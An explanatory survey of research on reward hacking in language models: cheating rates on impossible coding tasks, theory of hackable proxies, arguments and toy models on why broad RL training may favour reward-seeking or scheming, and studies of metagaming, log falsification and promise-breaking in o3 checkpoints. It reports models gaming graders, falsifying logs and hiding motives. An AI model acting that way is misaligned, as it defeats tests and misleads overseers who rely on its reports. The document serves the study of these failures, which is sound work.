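| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Cheating on impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |

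The first row comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. The earlier model ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model when the card appeared in April.

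Results from independent benchmarks are more mixed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers tasks with software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one 13.9% of the time. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined honest wins with little cheating. But how much a model cheated in one kind of game did not predict how much it cheated in another.

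*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut and found the opposite of the usual trend. Kimi K2.5 cheated least, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most, at 76.1%. A prompt telling the agents to use only valid methods lowered cheating by just 6 percentage points on average. The low cheating rates elsewhere therefore don't show that abler models have lost the tendency to cheat. Models also differ in how their developers trained them to behave, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of ability or of breadth.

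More capable models might cheat less, partly because they get stuck less often. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that weaker models cheated more often on science and mathematics problems they could not solve honestly. The correlation between accuracy and this cheating rate was −0.86. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the number of models that cheated, out of eight tested, tended to rise with the difficulty of the programming task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating began during training when the true reward levelled off or dropped.

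*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause of cheating inside three open models. It used everyday stories to extract a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, this pattern rose over the turns before a model cheated. Moderately suppressing it reduced cheating in Alibaba's Qwen model, but suppressing it too much led the model to read failing tests as passing. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the pattern did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that failed honestly. Being stuck also does not fully explain cheating, because only 16.3% of judgements found cheating on a *BAITBENCH* task with nothing in the data to learn.

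Less cheating may not shrink the gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* also found that when stronger models cheat, graders more often count the result as correct. Suppose the four-task assistant gets stuck on 40% of its coding tasks, cheats on half of those and gets credit for one in five of those cheats. Its score includes 4 percentage points of undeserved passes. After broader training, it gets stuck on only 10% and still cheats on half of those, but now gets credit for four in five cheats. The cheating rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but undeserved passes still add 4 points to the score.

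### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when there is a proxy that no system can exploit. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

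Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can clean any combination of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because switching to a plan with a higher proxy score never makes the owner worse off.

Once the robot can act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may mix actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is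 because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums use weights that rank policies differently, some small changes to the probabilities will raise one sum and lower the other.

For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions for this result, adding that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. But a proxy that is unhackable for one list can become hackable when the list grows. Suppose the robot's house also has a study, which is worth 1 to the owner but is missing from the proxy. Even without randomness, the proxy now gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the kitchen and the study, although the owner prefers the reverse. New tools and tasks can similarly make a proxy hackable when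 it was safe for a smaller set of actions.

Language models choose their words with continuously adjustable probabilities, so the stricter result already applies to a model with a single task. Adding rewards for other tasks doesn't avoid it, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself one reward. But "hackable" does not mean that training will find the bad policy. The definition counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could solve climate change instead of washing the dishes. Skalse and colleagues note that the robot is very unlikely to do this while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes asking whether optimising a reasonable proxy brings the true reward below some threshold.

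### Goals left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that measure only some of what people care about. In their example, the true value of a recommendation system to its designers is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

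Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts attention to revenue and engagement, which the reward measures, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no amount can drop below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

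Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each extra unit of a good brings less benefit or takes more resources to produce. Second, at least one good omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for any fixed, incomplete reward, however the system optimises it.

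Breadth affects these conditions in opposite ways. A new grader may measure something that the others omit, such as the variety of content. This protects the recommendations only if the system also aims for variety when making them, not just on the task with that grader. But new abilities can put more things at risk. An assistant that only writes replies cannot delete a customer's files, so a reward that omits those files does little harm. Once training on office work gives the assistant access to them, the same omission can do much more harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a related danger. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises for results over a large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

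Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the system leave everything the reward omits unchanged, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything that matters, and it gets harder as the system's reach grows. The second is for people to keep revising the reward to cover whatever they currently value most at the margin. Each version guarantees an improvement for small changes to the world, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world more slowly than people can respond. With a hundred tasks, developers would have to keep revising a hundred such rewards.

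## Why training on many tasks may favour seeking reward itself

Storing test answers and padding essays each work on only one kind of task. Reward-seeking is a more general strategy, in which the model works out what the current grader is likely to reward and does that. On a coding task, the four-task assistant would predict which inputs the tests cover, and in a support chat it would predict what makes customers leave five stars. Training on varied situations cannot rule out this strategy. The most serious argument against training on more tasks is that it favours reward-seeking over the alternatives.

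### The argument from selection

Knowing how a particular database works helps the assistant on one kind of task, so only the rewards from that task strengthen the knowledge. Asking what will earn a good mark can help on every task, so if the assistant trains on a hundred tasks, the rewards from all hundred strengthen that habit.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They asked when training would produce a model that searches for actions that serve some objective, instead of one that stores a rule for each situation. Suppose training has a fixed budget *P* for *N* environments. It can spend *x* on a general search ability, which improves performance everywhere by *f*(*x*), and split the rest equally among the environments. Performance in each environment is then

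*f*(*x*) + (*P* − *x*)/*N*

If *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, the best choice of *x* is 0.25 with one environment, 25 with ten and 100, the whole budget, with twenty. Training on more environments therefore favours general ability over stored rules, but the formula doesn't specify which objective the search will optimise.

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the objective a model learns could well be reward. Cotra imagined a company using human feedback to train a model called Alex on a very wide range of tasks, which gives Alex a good understanding of people and of its own situation. Because raters have biases and make mistakes, Alex can get more reward by predicting their reactions than by always being honest. Cotra called this strategy "playing the training game".

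Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a related argument the same year in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. If rewards are wrong in the same way on many tasks, training reinforces a goal that matches the error. Even without a shared error, a model may focus on the feedback process itself, which is present on every task.

### Which motives earn the most reward

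Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines these arguments. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many computations, which it calls *cognitive patterns*. Training strengthens a pattern when it leads to rewarded actions. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to bring about a particular outcome. This definition describes behaviour and does not assume that anything inside the model resembles a human desire.

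Mallen predicts which motivations will gain influence by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and asking whether pursuing each outcome would also cause the motivation to be reinforced. In the main example, a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests does well, but it could do better by also passing the erroneous tests and getting a higher score from the reward model. The motivation its designers intended therefore does not earn the most reward.

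Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward, or something very close to it in the chain of causes.
- A *schemer* wants something else, such as power in the long run, and earns reward so that training will leave it with influence after release.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

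Training on many tasks matters most when a model's motivations are a kludge, a patchwork in which each motivation is tailored to particular environments. In an unfamiliar environment, such a model has no tailored motivation, though it may already know what would score well. Reward-seeking then scores higher than the patchwork, so training gives reward-seeking more influence over the model's behaviour. Mallen compares this to the way language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising each document.

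But a patchwork of motivations can survive if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, because one motivation for each kind is enough. A thousand coding tasks that are all graded by tests would do little to remove it. Using many unrelated graders is the main way to make their errors cancel, but it also strengthens the incentive to seek reward itself. The more the graders differ, the harder it is for a fixed set of habits to score well on all of them, and the more a model gains by working out what each one rewards.

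### A mathematical model of the race

*Physics of RL*, from March 2026, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If a share *p* of attempts are reward-seeking, the expected reward in one environment is

E[reward] = *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*L*

where *Q* is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and *L* is the average of the others. *Q* measures reward-seeking skill and *L* measures *local skill*, the heuristics that work in this environment without any thought of reward. The difference *Q* − *L* is the *skill gap*. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.2, the expected reward is 0.204.

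All three quantities change during training. To keep them between 0 and 1, the model works with a transformed version of each, equivalent to its log-odds, which for *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If training follows the steepest path towards higher expected reward, the log-odds change at these rates:

- Reward-seeking: *α<sub>p</sub>* *p*(1 − *p*)(*Q* − *L*)
- Reward-seeking skill: *α<sub>Q</sub>* *p* *Q*(1 − *Q*)
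- Local skill: *α<sub>L</sub>* (1 − *p*) *L*(1 − *L*)

Each *α* is a *learnability*, which sets how fast training changes the corresponding quantity. In the first line, reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Reward-seeking is rare at the start of training, so nearly all the practice goes to local skill. If local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a skill advantage that local skill is slow to close, or if it starts without one but improves quickly enough to soon gain one.

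More environments change the speeds through *transfer*. Suppose that *N* environments are alike and that a fraction *c* of each improvement in one carries over to each of the others. The effective learnability is then

*α*(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

*c* can differ among the habit of reward-seeking, the skill of seeking reward well, and local skill. If reward-seeking skill transfers better than everything else, adding environments should eventually make reward-seeking dominant. If the habit and the skill transfer about equally well, adding environments favours reward-seeking when it already has an advantage or is very easy to improve.

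### From one environment to a hundred

Consider the numbers above, with 1% of attempts reward-seeking, a reward-seeking skill of 0.6 and a local skill of 0.2. Let all learnabilities be 1. Reward-seeking and the skill of doing it transfer well, with *c* = 0.9, and local skill hardly transfers, with *c* = 0.01. These values are illustrative, and working through the equations gives the following results:

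| | 1 environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Effective learnability of reward-seeking | 1 | 90.1 |
| Effective learnability of local skill | 1 | 1.99 |
| Share of reward-seeking attempts after long training | Below 1% | Nearly 100% |

With one environment, the share of attempts that are reward-seeking rises from 1% to about 1.02% while local skill catches up with reward-seeking skill, and then declines. With a hundred environments, reward-seeking skill stays about 0.4 above local skill as both improve. By the time local skill has doubled to 0.4, reward-seeking skill has reached about 0.8 and about 7% of attempts are reward-seeking. That share then rises rapidly until it includes almost all attempts.

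*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. In this example it is about 40. If local skill did not transfer at all, it would be about 30, and it would rise as reward-seeking became rarer at the start:

| Reward-seeking at the start | Critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 30 |
| 0.1% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | About 3,000 |

When reward-seeking is rare, the outcome depends on its starting share multiplied by its effective learnability. If it starts out ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many environments to compensate. Plotting the number of environments needed against the starting share on logarithmic axes therefore gives a nearly straight line.

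*Physics of RL* also simulated less uniform environments. It placed each one at a random point in an abstract space and made transfer weaken with distance. The simulations varied starting skills, starting shares and learnabilities, and used between 1 and 10,000 environments. The critical diversity again rose along a roughly straight line as the starting share fell, with similar slopes for three arrangements of the points. Only the slopes are informative, because the simulation rescaled the distances for each arrangement to bring the critical diversity into a convenient range.

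The simulations show what happens if reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill, but they cannot test those assumptions. *Physics of RL* suggests doing so by training small language models to reason about reward more often, measuring their skill gaps and transfer, and checking whether models with a lower starting share need more environments. Measurements on existing models have had mixed results so far. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during one OpenAI training run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

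### What changes at fixed compute

In the worked example, the hundred-environment model had a hundred times as much training in total, because each environment contributed as much as the single one did. A developer with a fixed budget would have to divide every learning rate by 100. The effective learnabilities would then be 0.9 for reward-seeking and 0.02 for local skill, compared with 1 for both in the narrow run, so reward-seeking would improve almost as quickly as in that run and local skill 50 times more slowly.

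The ratio between the two speeds is the same as before, so reward-seeking would still become dominant eventually, though this might take more than the available compute. If a narrow run just long enough to raise local skill from 0.2 to 0.6 were spread over the hundred environments, it would raise reward-seeking only to about 1.03% and leave local skill almost unchanged. Reward-seeking would become dominant after roughly 40 times as much compute as that run used. At fixed compute, breadth therefore changes which strategy has the advantage, but the advantage only matters if training lasts long enough.

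Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. They introduced it in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A *trait* is any property of a model's behaviour, and the framework describes quantitatively how training pressures make traits more or less common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

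Apollo Research checked the framework on several models and training procedures, which is evidence that it correctly describes how traits change. Whether varied training makes a particular model seek reward also depends on how much reward-seeking increases the model's reward on its tasks and how well reward-seeking transfers between them, both of which developers would have to measure.

### Traits that spread without earning reward

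A trait can also spread because it tends to accompany something that earns reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to the long tails of male widowbirds. In a 1982 experiment, a biologist cut the tail feathers of some males and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more mates, although there was no evidence that a longer tail made them better at defending territory.

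To track hitchhiking, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which in full gives the change in a trait's average level as the sum of two terms:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E[*ω* Δ*z*]

The first term, *selection*, is the covariance between an answer's trait score *z* and the factor *ω* by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The second term, *transmission*, accounts for any change that the step makes to the trait score of the same answer. Transmission is zero for traits that an observer can score from the text, because a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for internal traits, such as a pattern of activity that represents a concept, because training can change how the model represents that concept.

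Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are flattering, and one training step makes these answers 20% more likely on average. Their share rises to 12%. In general, for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection term is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the average *ω* with the trait and without it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also appears in the toy model of reward-seeking, in both cases because selection works on differences between answers and so cannot spread a trait that none or all of them have.

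Soubki and colleagues first tested the Price equation on an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on an action's quality, not on the trait. They varied only how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality, and the equation closely matched these changes.

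Training can reinforce a trait that merely accompanies correct answers, which is called hitchhiking, so the effect of breadth depends on which associations the tasks share. If confident wording accompanies correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, training on all three can reinforce it, even if every grader checks only the answer. The confidence may then appear in medical advice, where it can mislead. If confidence accompanies correct answers in some tasks and wrong answers in others, the effects partly cancel out. Developers can measure this during training by scoring sampled answers for a fixed trait and comparing how the probabilities of those answers change.

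The association can also come from a small quirk of the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on scores from judges prompted to have a preference, such as for one animal over another, and found that the trained model could pick up the preference. In two settings, the researchers scored every answer with two judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference. The difference made up only a few per cent of the variation in reward, but removing it stopped the model from picking up the preference.

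The effect was fragile, and in one case it disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference. But replacing the judges' scores with simple rankings made no detectable difference in two settings, so limiting the size of scores may not prevent this kind of transfer. A developer who uses the same judge on a hundred tasks may spread the judge's quirks this way, whatever the tasks are about.

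### Honest skills also transfer

The argument from selection applies to anything that is useful in every environment, and reward-seeking is only one example. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well without any thought of reward. The same is true of careful reading, checking one's work and working out what a user wants. Someone who replied guessed that it also holds for most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for.

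In the toy model, such skills make local skill transfer better, and even a little transfer has a large effect. When local skill had a transfer of 0.01 and reward-seeking had 0.9, reward-seeking could learn at most 90 times as fast as local skill, however many environments there were. That was fast enough for reward-seeking to take over when it made up 1% of attempts at the start, but at 0.1% it would lose even with a million environments. The straight line on the graph therefore holds only while the transfer of local skill is negligible, and broad training that teaches general honest skills could keep reward-seeking from ever taking over.

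The defence of the argument is that honest skills cannot earn the rewards that come from grading errors. If a user prefers flattery to a correct diagnosis, reasoning carefully about the diagnosis earns less than working out what the user wants to hear. The toy model leaves this out by letting both skills reach a perfect score. If honest work could never earn more than 0.9 while reward-seeking could earn 1, the gap between them would never close. Better graders therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, because they raise the maximum reward for honest work.

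But local skill in the toy model from *Physics of RL* can include dishonest habits, such as storing test answers, if the trained model picked them up without thinking about the grader. The toy model does not separate good conduct from bad, and a reward-seeker might behave well after training, for example if it asks what a good grader would want. A rise in reward-seeking therefore does not directly measure proxy-goal divergence. It mainly changes how a model behaves in new situations. When an assistant summarises a contract, a habit of storing test answers has no effect, but a reward-seeker would look for whatever the reader seems likely to reward.

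### When reward-seeking depends on local skill

Knowing what the tests check doesn't help an assistant that cannot program. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not improve attempts that use reward-seeking, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader therefore suggested that reward-seeking might be parasitic on task-specific skill. If all its success comes from that skill, the extra reasoning adds nothing, and a model would do better to put the effort into the task.

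*Physics of RL* suggests that this dependence could instead make reward-seeking more likely. If everything the model learns about programming also helps it reason about the grader, but not the reverse, skill specific to programming has difficulty catching up with reward-seeking. A reward-seeking assistant would program as well as any other assistant and would also know when to exploit the tests.

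Each argument holds under different conditions. When thinking about the grader helps, such as by revealing a loophole or an unstated requirement, shared skill preserves the advantage. Otherwise there is no advantage to preserve, and any penalty for long reasoning discourages thinking about the grader. Such thinking should often add nothing on well-specified tasks with sound graders. Vague tasks give a model more reason to consider what the grader rewards.

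### Whether reward becomes a goal at all

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner challenged the assumption that reinforcement learning makes a network seek reward. Reward is a signal that changes the network, but the network need not represent reward or want it. Turner describes reward as chiselling patterns into the network, each active in certain contexts. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish might learn to move its arm when it sees rubbish in front of it, without representing or wanting reward.

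Reward also strengthens only what the system actually does. If the robot never tampers with its reward counter, training never reinforces tampering, however much reward it would have brought. So one cannot infer a system's goals from what would have maximised its score.

*Physics of RL* accepts most of this. In the extreme case, a system could memorise a good action for every training situation and never represent reward. But language models have read a great deal about grading and how developers train AI, and some have reasoned about reward during training without anyone teaching them to. If such reasoning leads to higher scores, Turner's own account implies that reward will strengthen it.

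Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained system seeks reward, but it is stronger for narrow training than for broad training. A set of learned reactions can handle a few familiar tasks. When training covers many tasks and keeps adding new ones, the model more often faces situations for which it has learned no reaction but can guess what the grader will reward.

### How much depends on the starting model

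In the toy model, the early growth rate of reward-seeking is proportional to the square of its share, so if the habit is ten times rarer, it grows a hundred times more slowly. The research group Geodesic calls such effects *rich-get-richer dynamics* and uses its own toy model to study how the starting point affects the outcome. It proposes focusing on the AI model just before heavy reinforcement learning, when pretraining and early fine-tuning have already given it many of its dispositions.

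*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that exploration determines which motivations training can reward or penalise. If the assistant always approaches a task by trying to help the user, training rewards successful attempts to help over failed ones but never compares helpfulness with reward-seeking. Mallen likewise thinks that many current models finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

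A model's starting dispositions could therefore matter more than the breadth of its training, particularly in short runs. But the same initial share of reward-seeking is more dangerous in broader training, because a habit too rare to become dominant with 30 tasks may do so with 300. More varied tasks also give a model more chances to try reward-seeking for the first time. A low initial share helps most when training is short or honest skills transfer well.

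Developers may also find it hard to lower the starting share. They could filter the supervised fine-tuning data to remove examples that show a bad trait, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied traits that Google's Gemini acquired in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda did not study reward-seeking, but if it passes from one model to another in this way, it could survive a filter that removes every visible example.

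### Other motives that fit the training

Even if training on many tasks favours a general motive over a patchwork of narrower ones, that motive need not be reward. A schemer that wants power also earns high reward in every environment, because it needs the reward to keep its influence. We therefore can't use training scores to distinguish it from a model that seeks reward itself. The toy model doesn't separate the two either, since its author says that much of the analysis applies equally to other patterns that are useful on enough tasks, such as seeking power.

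Mallen lists several considerations that might decide whether training produces schemers or reward-seekers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Reasoning from a distant goal to the need for reward takes extra time, which favours reward-seekers, though specialised habits are faster still. If scheming never changes behaviour during training, the unused parts of it may gradually disappear, leaving only the pursuit of reward. Mallen gives no measurements of how strong these effects are.

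Developers can also select against reward-seekers by offering a model high reward for something plainly harmful and seeing whether it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to remove its reward-seeking. A model that aims to keep its influence would refuse, as would one with the motives its designers intended. Such tests can therefore remove simple reward-seekers but may leave behind models that are better at hiding their motives.

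Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, extends the framework to a model with several motivations in each domain. Rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it and weakens the others, and the change spreads to similar domains. Developers can therefore ask whether a change to training affects what the model does or why it does it. Closing a coding loophole with a better test stops one action, but it weakens reward-seeking as a motive only if another motive, such as an interest in working software, produced the solutions that the new test rewards.

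The main uncertainty is what training selects. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, considers a Darwinian picture in which *circuits*, groups of connected units that carry out a computation, compete for survival during training. The picture's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. A similar problem affects reward-seeking. The argument from selection applies in full if a model uses the same machinery to think about a coding task's grader and a customer's rating, because a hundred tasks then reinforce one habit. If it uses separate machinery, training reinforces many small habits that only look alike from outside, and adding tasks gives none of them much advantage.

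## Whether reinforcement learning has made models seek reward

Training scores can't show whether a model seeks reward, because a model with the intended goal scores just as well on a task with a sound grader. Researchers have studied what models write while they reason, and how their behaviour changes when their beliefs about the grader change. Much of the best evidence comes from one training run at OpenAI.

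Cheating isn't a reliable sign of reward-seeking either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

| | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks about reward** | A model concludes that storing the test answers would score higher, and stores them | A model considers storing the answers but expects a grader to catch it, so it solves the task |
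| **Does not** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles because that earns points | A model solves the task without considering its score |

A model that behaves well because it predicts that a grader would catch misbehavior is the hardest to detect, since its finished work doesn't show that this is the reason.

### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used the word *metagaming* on OpenAI's alignment blog for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the story of the task. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that went into OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model was given a software issue that was impossible to fix. The reasoning of a version from late in training included speculation about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

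Metagaming became more common during this training, both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which check for misconduct such as lying or deliberate underperformance. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training had included no alignment environments, so the behaviour apparently transferred from other kinds of task.

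Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also got no better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly, which suggests that its inclination to think about testing had changed more than its ability to recognise a test. Incentives also mattered, since the model's remarks about being in an evaluation became more frequent over training when a high score would have blocked its release, but not when a low score would have.

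A model can think about a grader without obeying it. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare throughout this part of the run, and the rate of misconduct on a test about misleading a safety board ended close to where it began. The researchers also found no sign of the malicious persona that can appear in emergent misalignment.

Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. Metagaming on the impossible coding task barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. On one test of deliberate underperformance, both metagaming and misconduct increased. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model improved on the log test because it had become honest for good reasons or had only stopped mentioning the grader.

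### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model can act on a belief about its grader without stating that belief in its reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore define reward-seeking as the extent to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what the model does.

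The easiest way to change a model's belief about what graders reward would be to state a different one in the prompt. This sometimes works. A late version of o3, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the user because the real graders would reward that, so it would have passed as loyal to the user while seeking reward.

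Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model with invented documents:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as the users, wants the opposite. In one such world, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python language, and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These stated what the authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might have copied the example.
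3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

If *G* is the grader, *D* the other authority, *f* the feature and ¬*f* its opposite, the *grader gap* is

*R*(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D<sub>f</sub>*)

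where *R* is the share of answers with the feature. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a gap below zero, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero, however fond it was of comprehensions to begin with.

The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions, it might use them because it assumes that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted them. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences rules out this kind of inference as an explanation.

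When averaging over many tests, the researchers converted each rate *R* to log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. A rise from 90% to 98% is about five times as large in log-odds as a rise from 46% to 54%, though both are 8 points.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the same o3 run that the metagaming study had examined. They used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The four authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which made six pairs. Covering both directions for every pair and style required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

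Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over all three rivals grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened every gap. The researchers also examined longer reasoning and several other explanations, but found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

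Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested beliefs about honesty. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

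| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents. So the belief that the grader rewards finishing made it little or no worse, and the opposite belief made it far more honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both repeatedly mentioned honesty. On the test about falsifying logs, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

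A developer who saw only the 9% could mistake the late checkpoint for an honest model. Its honesty depended on a belief about the grader and might not last if the model expected a different grader or none.

### Checking the measure on models with known motives

Nobody knows in advance what o3 was pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training they could specify. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and pleasing users was the least thoroughly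 learned of the three motives.

A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that contained the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour on the choice between comprehensions and loops changed as follows:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
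| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

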